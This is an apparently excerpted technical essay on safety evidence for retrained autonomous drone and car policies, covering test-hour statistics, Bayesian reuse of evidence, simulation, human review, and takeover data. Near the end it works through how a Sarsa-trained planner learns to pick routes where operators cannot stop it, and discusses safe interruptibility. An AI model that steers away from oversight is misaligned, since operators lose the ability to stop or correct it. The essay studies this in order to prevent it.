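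In new simulated flights, the resulting policy scored 29.3% higher than the best rival offline method and had 54.2% fewer collision-risk events (moments when two drones were less than 30 metres apart). A rival that departed further from the log scored poorly. This supports the idea that recorded flights are useful evidence mainly about policies that behave much like the one that flew them.

The team also tested the policy with users and targets moving along real road layouts from Hong Kong, which were not in the log. The policy had fewer collision-risk events than the controller that produced the log in all six settings, although another offline method had fewer still in two of them. With six drones along a main-road corridor, the rate fell from 1.08 events per time step to 0.73, which an operator would still not call safe.

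Wang and colleagues also prove that the update improves the policy, but only as measured by the critic's predicted score, averaged over situations in the log, and only if the critic ranks nearby actions correctly. The proof therefore gives no confidence bound on real performance. The evidence that the drones flew better came from flying the new policy in the simulator, and an operator with only a log would not have had that evidence.

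### Failure-free flying time

Flying the candidate avoids these difficulties because it produces direct evidence, but the amount of flying needed is very large. If a policy loses control at an average rate of λ times an hour, its chance of flying T hours without a loss is e^(−λT). The operator wants a test so long that a policy at the limit of acceptability would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives

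T = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ.

An operator that will accept one loss of control in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours without one to support that rate with 95% confidence. The fleet flies 100 hours a week, so testing each version would take 300 weeks, or nearly six years. If one loss of control occurs during the test, the total rises to about 47,000 hours. With monthly updates, each version flies only about 430 hours before the next replaces it. At the same confidence level, a month without a loss of control supports a rate no better than one in about 145 hours.

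Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for road vehicles in a 2016 RAND report. Smith (2018) quotes their figures in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list. To show a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years.

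After a loss of control during the test, the operator has to decide whether the earlier hours still count. Restarting the count after a repair can be the more lenient choice. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. For the invented fleet, which method is stricter depends on when the failure occurs. If it occurs after 5,000 hours, a restart requires 30,000 more hours, while keeping the record requires about 42,000. If it occurs after 20,000 hours, a restart still requires 30,000 more, but keeping the record requires only about 27,000. A cautious operator would calculate both and fly the longer test.

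A long record can also reveal a trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of takeovers by human drivers in Waymo's test cars (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). Waymo kept updating the software during that time. A falling takeover rate is good evidence that a developer's updates have tended to help, but weaker evidence about the latest update, which could reverse the trend.

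### What confidence before the first flight adds

The 30,000-hour calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the candidate. Zhao and colleagues object that earlier mileage estimates ignored what engineers know before road testing begins. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later message to the same mailing list, also makes this objection and points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions. Its author still finds the simple calculation useful because some developers claim high levels of safety from far too little driving.

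Bayes' theorem combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the operator's experience suggests a 10% chance that an update is harmful. If it is not, the policy loses control once in 10,000 hours. After T failure-free hours, the chance that the update is harmful is

0.1e^(−hT) / (0.1e^(−hT) + 0.9e^(−T/10,000)),

where h is the hourly rate at which a harmful update loses control. The table shows the result for three values of h.

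| Rate if the update is harmful | After 300 hours (3 weeks) | After 3,000 hours (30 weeks) | After 30,000 hours (300 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 0.6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 7.8% | 0.7% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 5,000 hours | 9.7% | 7.6% | 0.6% |

Three weeks of flying are enough to show that a gross regression is unlikely, but they barely change the operator's estimate of the chance that an update has doubled the accident rate. Supporters of frequent updates can fairly say that gross regressions matter most. A 10% chance of a doubled rate raises the expected rate by only a tenth, and an update that fixes a known fault may easily be worth that increase.

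The argument is weaker for a long series of updates. Suppose each monthly update has a 10% chance of doubling the current loss rate, and none makes the fleet safer. The expected rate rises by 10% each month and is about 3.1 times the original after a year. Three weeks of flying each month would probably not reveal any single increase. As with gradual forgetting, the operator needs to compare the running total of losses with the original policy's record.

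This calculation also depends on the 10% chance of harm. If the true chance were 40%, then after three weeks without a failure there would still be about a 3% chance that the policy loses control once in 100 hours. An operator eager to release the policy could choose a low figure without noticing that doing so already assumes the policy is probably safe.

### Conservative ways to carry evidence over

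Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. The assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, such as "I am 80% sure that this policy fails in fewer than one flight in 10,000". The assessor then calculates which set of detailed beliefs, among all those consistent with these statements, gives the least confidence in the policy.

The caution is needed because reasonable shortcuts can be wrong. For example, an operator might use their beliefs about the old policy's reliability as the starting point for assessing the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this produces optimistic predictions even when the new policy is certain to be at least as good as the old one.

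Suppose the old policy either never loses control or does so once in 100 hours on average, and the two possibilities are equally likely. An update makes a faulty policy ten times safer, so that it loses control once in 1,000 hours, and doesn't introduce faults into a policy that had none. The new policy then flies 1,000 hours without a failure. An assessor who still used the old policy's possible failure rates would conclude that a fault is almost impossible, because a policy that fails once in 100 hours would hardly ever last 1,000. The assessor would then expect about one loss of control in 2 million hours. But because the update made failures rarer, a faulty policy has a 37% chance of passing the test, and the correct expected rate is about one loss in 3,700 hours.

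A general belief that new versions are usually better is not enough either. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which failure-free operation of the old system at first raises conservative confidence in the new one, but lowers it after about 500 million successful uses. An extremely good record is evidence that the old system was exceptional, and the assessor never said that a new version would probably beat an exceptional one.

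The paradox disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger statement, that the new version is probably no worse however good the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. With an unlimited failure-free record for the old version and n failure-free flights by the new one, the confidence that the new version meets its target approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

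Here p is the highest acceptable chance of failure per flight, ε is a stricter limit that the assessor has some confidence both versions meet, and φ is the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse.

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, ε is 1 in 10,000 and φ is 90%. Before the new version has flown, n is 0 and the formula gives 90%, so evidence from the old policy cannot raise the operator's confidence above its confidence in the update. With the fleet making about 200 half-hour flights a week, the operator would reach 99% confidence after about 2,660 flights, or 13 weeks. If it ignored the old record and began with 80% confidence that the new version met the stricter level, it would need about 3,560 flights, or 18 weeks, so in this example even a perfect and endless record for the old policy saves less than five weeks.

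The case for unconditional improvement is also easier to make for some changes than for others. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can act on its own. If the monitor works as designed, the new system can fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. The same argument doesn't work for retraining, which can fix some failures and introduce others. The researchers also note that developers may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which doesn't necessarily make it safer.

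In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who has some confidence that a system contains no faults. Such confidence may be realistic for a one-page braking rule, but few engineers would claim it for a neural network that steers by camera.

Even when the policy stays the same, evidence from old conditions can count for little in new ones. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in one city. Adverse situations fall from 14% of its driving to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to later work. The invented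 operator also usually has the opposite problem, because a policy with a good summer record has to work in winter. The assumption that the new conditions are no worse would then be false.

Prior confidence also matters when test results are not independent, as with 100 flights round the same bridge in the same week. For such tests, Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because good results eventually lower the conservative estimate. They also find that each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

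None of these methods can make up for a poor log. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether a vehicle should intervene. Such software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. The missing information could also hide a regression. Four failures before an update and four after it look like no change, even if the first four were needless stops and the second four were missed cables.

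Salako and Muhammad also describe a less demanding use of the mathematics, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The operator asks only whether the fleet is likely to get through the next limited period safely, keeps early exposure small, and extends the period as failure-free operation accumulates. This suits staged release, but it justifies only the next step. A regulator who wants to know the accident rate over the policy's life would still have to wait.

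### Evidence from simulation

A simulator can supply far more flight hours than a fleet can. A hundred computers that each run ten times faster than real time produce 30,000 flight hours in 30 hours. The operator can then apply the 3/λ rule, but the result holds only for the simulated vehicle. To extend it to real drones, the operator has to show that the simulator predicts real failures.

The current policy's record can be used to check the simulator. If real drones needed a takeover once in 100 hours, mostly in gusts near bridge piers, simulated drones running that policy should need takeovers about as often and in the same places. If they do, the old record supports the candidate's simulated results without anyone assuming that the two policies are equally safe. However, the check covers only the conditions that the current policy encountered. A candidate that flies closer to the piers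 may meet eddies for which the simulator's predictions haven't been tested.

Simulation is also good at comparing two policies, because both can face the same gusts and obstacles. Suppose the current policy fails 95 of 10,000 simulated flights and the candidate fails 120. If each policy flew different flights, chance could plausibly explain the difference of 25. But suppose they flew the same flights, and both failed in 90 of them, the current policy alone in 5, and the candidate alone in 30. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the candidate would occur about once in 90,000 such comparisons. Engineers can therefore detect that a candidate is worse long before they can say how safe either policy is, and they can examine the 30 new failures one by one.

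### How far proofs carry over

A proof that does not depend on the policy can still apply in full after an update. For example, the proof for the monitor's braking rule remains valid as long as its assumptions about speed and braking still hold. Reusing such proofs can greatly reduce the flying needed.

The monitor in the earlier example failed to prevent a collision once in every 1,000 times it had to act. If collisions were the only way to lose a drone, the policy could need the monitor to act as often as once in 10 hours and still meet the target of one loss in 10,000 hours. The operator could show with 95% confidence that the intervention rate was no higher than that by flying 30 hours without an intervention, or 300 hours with no more than 20. The candidate would need at most three weeks of flying instead of 300 weeks.

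The reduction in required evidence depends on the monitor failing no more than once in 1,000 emergencies, which takes about 3,000 successful interventions to support. The operator can collect these over many versions of the policy, or in staged tests, because the monitor does not change. But the old interventions count only if the new policy leads to the same kinds of emergencies. If the monitor had to stop slow approaches under the current policy and has to stop fast ones under the candidate, the operator has to start a new record for fast approaches.

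Proofs about the policy itself are harder to reuse after an update. SafeAdapt's certificate, for example, covers only the hazards that engineers labelled. Other methods limit how much the update may change the probability of each action. Anisimov and colleagues point out that the guarantee from one such method, SPoRt, weakens as a mission gets longer and eventually becomes meaningless.

A small limit on how much more likely each action can become is not enough to prove a new policy safe, though it may be quite safe. The increases multiply from step to step, which is also what undermines importance weighting. Suppose the old policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident in a mission, and no action is more than 1.1 times as likely under the new policy. The chance of an accident after 50 steps is then at most 117 in 10,000, or about 1.2%. After 97 steps, which take less than five seconds at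 20 commands a second, the bound exceeds 100% and excludes nothing.

### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how often updates cause harm, how much harm they cause, and how many of the harmful ones pass the tests before release. Operators could measure all three. The recall filings from Waymo and Tesla describe individual bad releases, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many releases caused no trouble.

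A useful record would list every candidate policy, including those the operator rejected. For each one, it would give the size of the change, the tests it passed, any behaviour that later proved worse and by how much, and how many hours passed before anyone noticed. It would also report accidents and takeovers separately for each version and type of condition.

Even this record would take time to build. To claim with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of updates are harmful, an operator would need 29 updates without harm. At one a month, that takes almost two and a half years. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 harmless updates. Twenty-five operators who pooled their monthly results could reach that number in a year, but they would have to show that their vehicles and training methods were similar enough to count together. Each update would also need enough flying to reveal any harm,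 so the pooled figure would be most reliable for large regressions.

Researchers could get a rough answer sooner by retraining one policy 100 times on the same data, with different random starting conditions, and comparing every result with the original in the same simulated flights. Repeating this for small updates, large updates and new seasons would show which kinds of retraining usually preserve old behaviour. If small updates almost never caused a regression that the standard tests missed, the case for treating each one as a new product would be much weaker. If one in ten did, operators who rely on the old policy's record would have to explain why their own updates are different.

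## Whether human review and intervention still work as the vehicle learns

All four positions rely on people at some point. Certification needs reviewers to judge the evidence for each version, and staged release needs remote pilots to take over when a new policy flies badly. Engineers also decide which hazards a monitor guards against and which actions a learning constraint forbids. Learning makes these jobs harder because what people knew about the old policy may not hold for the new one.

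### What a reviewer can inspect

The FAA warns that the properties of training data, like a network's weights, are often inscrutable to human review. A reviewer does better to look for decisions that have changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for language-model systems, measures this with a drift statistic,

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

which is the share of cases x in which the two versions decide differently.

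Suppose the invented operator's engineers run both policies on 2,000 recorded scenes and note whether each would pass left, pass right, hover or return. If 30 decisions differ, D is 1.5% and the reviewer can examine all 30. *RADE* treats such differences as reasons for review, not as failures, since some will be improvements. D misses changes within a category, such as when both policies pass a cable on the left but the candidate passes 2 metres closer.

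*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a way to compare two policies by showing where their decisions lead, which a single scene doesn't show. One policy controls a simulated vehicle while a program checks which action the other would choose. When they disagree, the program lets the second policy take over for a few steps, records where the vehicle ends up, and returns to the point of disagreement. The two policies later swap roles, because the one in control determines which situations arise. The program ranks the disagreements by how differently the two policies value the places they reach, and shows a person the top five as paired clips.

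In Amitai and Amir's experiments, people identified the better of two agents more reliably with these paired clips than with clips chosen for each agent separately. The paired clips were no worse at conveying how the agents' behavior differed. The experiments used a video game and a simulated highway, so the results support the method but do not show that it works for a drone among cables.

Because the ranking uses the policies' own estimates of value, it can put a change that matters for safety near the bottom. In the earlier footpath example, the new route scored much better than the old one, so its clip would rank high and a reviewer might notice the people underneath. If the two routes had scored the same, the clip would rank near the bottom and the reviewer might never see it. An operator should therefore also show reviewers some disagreements chosen at random and some chosen by other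 measures, such as distance to the nearest person.

Such distances are also worth comparing separately. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tested several driving policies on scenes edited to look like night. Three planned to drive 12% to 37% faster, and their paths passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to a pedestrian. Another policy, the only one that also used a laser sensor, planned to drive 8% slower and keep further away. For every policy, the change in lighting altered the plan more than removing the pedestrian did. The test compared different policies rather than successive versions of one, but a reviewer could run a current policy and its proposed replacement on the same edited scenes and list the smallest distances for each.

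Once reviewers find a worrying change, they need to know which data caused it. Suppose the candidate passes closer to cables, and its training data include 40 new flights by a pilot who flies close. The engineers could retrain without those flights and see whether the change disappears. They would need to repeat the training several times both with and without the flights, because different random starting conditions can also change a policy. This method works only if the cause is something in the data. In the earlier example of forgetting, the drone turned later because the new data contained no obstacles, so the engineers would have to add recordings with obstacles rather than remove any.

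### Whether reviewers notice a regression

Nobody appears to have published a test in which reviewers looked for a regression planted in a retrained vehicle policy. In the nearest experiment, reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a simple grid game, then corrected its moves. A program selected the policy that agreed best with the corrections from a set trained in advance, and the participant decided whether to adopt it as a replacement. The cycle ran five times.

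The researchers compared four ways of announcing the change. Some participants saw only a notice, and their agent updated automatically. Others watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The last method made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped or harmed the agent, especially when it had harmed it. Participants still tended to assume that feedback helps, even though the researchers had told them before each comparison that updates could make the agent worse.

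This is good evidence that the choice of scenes affects what reviewers notice. But the program chose the most revealing board using the true scoring rule, which also determined which policy was better. An operator with a complete and correct score could compare the policies without asking a person. Human review is most useful for harms that the score omits, and the experiment did not test those. Its participants were also judging a game, and a safety manager would have training and more time.

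Other studies have planted faults without presenting them as updates. *ASQ-IT* (2023) joined two simulated driving policies so that a particular event made the car stop driving normally and, in one version, try to hit other cars. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning then looked for the trigger. In one task, they first watched two videos that showed both the trigger and the change in behaviour. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) gave 15 experts a program with five planted faults and told them that it had numerous faults.

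A fault is easier to find when the reviewer knows it is there. A safety manager who has approved eleven harmless updates this year may check the twelfth less carefully than an experiment participant who has been told there is a fault. The manager also has to decide when to stop looking, whereas participants in a timed experiment stop when the time runs out.

### Updates that break the operator's expectations

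Remote pilots learn where a drone needs watching. Suppose the old policy needs a takeover in 20 of 1,000 passes, always beside wet steel. The pilots expect trouble there and catch 19 of the 20 failures. A new policy needs a takeover in only 10 of 1,000 passes, but always beside scaffolding, where the pilots have learned to relax, so they catch only 5. The new policy fails half as often, but uncaught failures rise from 1 to 5.

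In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect with an online game. Paid participants decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Participants could instead get a guaranteed correct answer and earn nothing. Always accepting the advice would also earn nothing on average, so to make money they had to learn when the AI made mistakes, for example on blue squares.

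Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the AI kept making mistakes on the same type of object. For another, it made mistakes on only some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. For a third group, it started making mistakes on objects it had previously got right. The third group did worse than participants whose AI never improved, because they had to learn a new rule for when to trust it. The other two updates, which introduced no new kind of mistake, improved the results.

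The size of the penalty explains how a better AI can do so much harm. Over 100 objects, a participant who knew the old rule perfectly would earn $3.20. If the update moved all the mistakes to other objects and the participant kept using the old rule, they would accept 80 recommendations, 15 of them wrong, and earn only 20 cents. Learning the new rule perfectly would raise earnings to $3.40, 20 cents more than before the update, so it would take another 1,500 objects to recover the $3.00 lost on the first 100. Real participants adjusted sooner than this extreme case assumes, but with frequent updates an operator might never recover the losses.

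Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They retrained two types of model with 5,000 examples instead of 200, on three tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. Every model became more accurate overall, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. They then penalized mistakes during training on examples that the old model had handled correctly. This could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

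The same penalty should suit a drone policy, because a new mistake on a familiar scene is a regression whether or not a pilot expected the drone to handle it correctly. But the penalty applies only to the recorded scenes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) goes further and fits the penalty to each user's experience. That would be awkward for a fleet, because twenty drones that share one policy may have several pilots, and a separate policy for each pilot would multiply the versions to test.

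Bansal and colleagues mention updates to Tesla's Autopilot as a similar problem, but they did not test a vehicle. No later experiment seems to have measured how retraining a navigation policy affects its remote pilots. The effect could be larger than in the game, because participants learned at once whether each decision was right, while a pilot who takes over early seldom finds out whether the drone would have recovered. But an employer can brief pilots and let them fly the new version in a simulator, ideally in the scenes where the reviewers found changed decisions.

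A briefing also has to counter excessive trust. Solomon and colleagues cite research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. The FAA wants to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors issues unless AI introduces risks that other automation lacks. Frequent retraining arguably introduces such a risk, since pilots trained on a conventional autopilot do not expect its weaknesses to change every month.

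### Interventions as training data

A takeover also gives the training program an example of what a person would have done. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) proposes training vehicles by having a person first demonstrate the task, then step in when the vehicle goes wrong, and later give feedback without taking control.

In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated quadrotor to land on a small platform. A participant first flew some landings, and a network learned to copy them and took control. The participant watched and could take over at any moment by holding a trigger on a joystick. The program added the participant's actions during each takeover to the training data and retrained the network while the simulation was still running.

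Four people took part. The table shows how often the resulting policies landed within half a metre of the platform's centre, averaged over the participants. Each policy made 100 test landings.

| Training landings | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 20 | 76% | 90% |

The combined method also needed about a third less human data on average. Training on interventions alone did worst, because an untrained network flew almost at random. The combined method probably did better than training on demonstrations alone because the interventions supplied examples of recovery, which demonstrations of good flying lack.

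These results make a good case for keeping intervention data, although four participants and one simulated task are too few to predict the gain for a working fleet. The method also needs a person to watch the vehicle at all times, and Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that it moves responsibility for preventing failures from developers to users. The policy changes while the pilot is supervising it, so the pilot's expectations may go out of date within a flight. Retraining between missions avoids this and leaves time for review. But the researchers warn that a long delay between a correction and its effect can make training unstable, because the pilot must keep correcting behaviour that the policy has not yet unlearned.

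Human interventions are imperfect training data because people make mistakes. The remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a stopped school bus was not a school bus gave an answer that the car should not learn to repeat. The absence of an intervention is even harder to interpret. If takeovers fall from 20 a week to 2, the policy may have improved, or the pilots may have stopped paying attention. An operator could find out which by having engineers check a random sample of flights without takeovers.

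### Learning to avoid the operator

Interventions can also affect learning by trial and reward. Suppose a drone's route planner chooses between two routes. Route A is worth 10 points, but half the time the operator orders the drone back midway, which makes the flight worth 0. Route B is worth 6 points and runs behind a hill, where the radio link is too weak for the operator to intervene.

Many learning methods keep a rating for each action and adjust it after each step towards

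reward + γ × (rating of the next action).

A method called Sarsa rates each action using the next action the drone actually took, even if the operator ordered it. Setting out on route A therefore gets a rating of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0, or 5 (with γ set to 1), and the planner chooses route B. Q-learning, another standard method, uses the best next action available. At the midway point the best action is to continue, so route A gets a rating of 10 and the planner chooses it. The planner trained with Sarsa has learned to choose the route on which nobody can stop it, although no engineer gave it that aim.

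Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, define a learner as safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. They also give a simple correction for Sarsa, in which the learning update uses the action the policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

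The log has to record the operator's orders separately from the task. If it records only that half the flights on route A ended midway with no points, even Q-learning will rate the route at 5. Deleting the interrupted flights may not help. If pilots order drones back mostly in strong wind, the remaining flights took place mostly in calm weather and make the route look easier than it is.

The proof for Q-learning also has conditions that a real drone would not meet. The learner must be able to get from any situation to any other, but a drone cannot recover from every crash. The learner must also keep trying every action in every situation. If an operator always intervened at the same point, the learner would never find out what lay beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some stop orders have no effect, and make this rarer as learning continues. That is acceptable in a simulator, but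 no operator would want it on a drone near a power line. Ignoring stop orders isn't necessary in the route example, because half the flights continue anyway.

It is less clear whether other methods are safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, a common way to train robots, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to agents that learn together, where interrupting one could change what the others learn.

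### When the vehicle should learn from a stop

A learner that ignores interruptions can be dangerous if the operator had a good reason for them. Suppose a crane is working beside route A on half the days, and the operator orders the drone back whenever it is there. If the drone continued on those days, collisions would bring the average score for those flights down to −30 points. The drone has never continued past the crane, so if its log does not record the crane, Q-learning still gives the route a value of 10. Without the operator, the route would be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−30), or −10, so the drone should learn to avoid it.

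Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the learner a correct reward, so an interruption adds no information about the task. In practice, an operator often intervenes because the reward omits something. The Cycle-of-Learning instead assumes that the learner should copy the person's action. Neither assumption holds every time an operator intervenes, so the training engineer needs to know the reason for each intervention.

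| Why the operator ordered a return | What it shows about the route | What the training engineer could do |
|---|---|---|
| A crane was working beside it | Continuing was dangerous | Add the crane to the data and penalise flying near it |
| The team was practising the return order | Nothing | Rate the route as if the drone had continued |
| The airspace closes at 6 p.m. every day | A late start leaves too little time | Give the planner the closing time |
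| The pilot misread the video | Nothing | Keep the takeover out of the examples to copy |

The penalty in the first row applies to the danger, not the stop, so the planner has an incentive to avoid cranes but not the operator. Scheduled stops, such as the closing time, need different treatment because the vehicle should plan for them. Orseau and Armstrong leave that problem open and suggest it may need a completely different solution.

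Recording reasons takes effort, and pilots may not always know exactly what worried them. They could choose a reason from a short list after landing, with "not sure" as an option, and an engineer could review the unclear cases. The reviewer of a route planner should also check whether a candidate more often uses routes with poor radio coverage or routes where operators have seldom intervened.

In a widely repeated story from 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described an extreme version of the same incentive, in which a simulated drone attacked its operator for refusing it permission to strike. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

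### Experiments on reviewers, pilots and interruptions

The most useful missing experiment would be to plant regressions in retrained vehicle policies and ask experienced reviewers to find them. Most of the updates should be harmless, as in service, and the reviewers should not know how many are bad. Some regressions should lower the mission score, while others should change only behavior that the score omits, such as flying over people. Researchers could then compare the regressions the reviewers find with those that automatic tests detect. If the reviewers found only regressions that the tests had already detected, their approval would add little safety, and an operator would do better to spend the money on more tests.

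Such an experiment needs many planted regressions to establish a low miss rate. If a reviewer catches all of 20 planted regressions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is still about 14%. To show a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence, the reviewer would have to catch 59 in a row. An operator could collect these results gradually by slipping an occasional bad candidate into the ordinary review queue, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching a drone.

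Researchers could repeat the design of Bansal and colleagues with pilots in a flight simulator. One group would keep the old policy, another would get an update that only removed failures, and a third would get an update whose policy failed less often but in new places. They would count missed and needless takeovers and measure how long pilots took to adjust, with and without a briefing. If pilots needed six weeks to relearn a drone's weaknesses, they would never catch up with monthly updates. If an hour in the simulator were enough, unfamiliarity would be a weak argument against frequent updates.

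The effect of interruptions would be the easiest to test. Researchers could train route planners in simulation with random stops, stops only for danger, and a mixture of both, and try several ways of handling the stops in the training data. They would then switch off the operator's orders and record which routes each planner chose and how often it flew into danger. A method would be worth trying on a real fleet's logs if planners trained with it kept using the supervised route after random stops but avoided it after stops for a crane.
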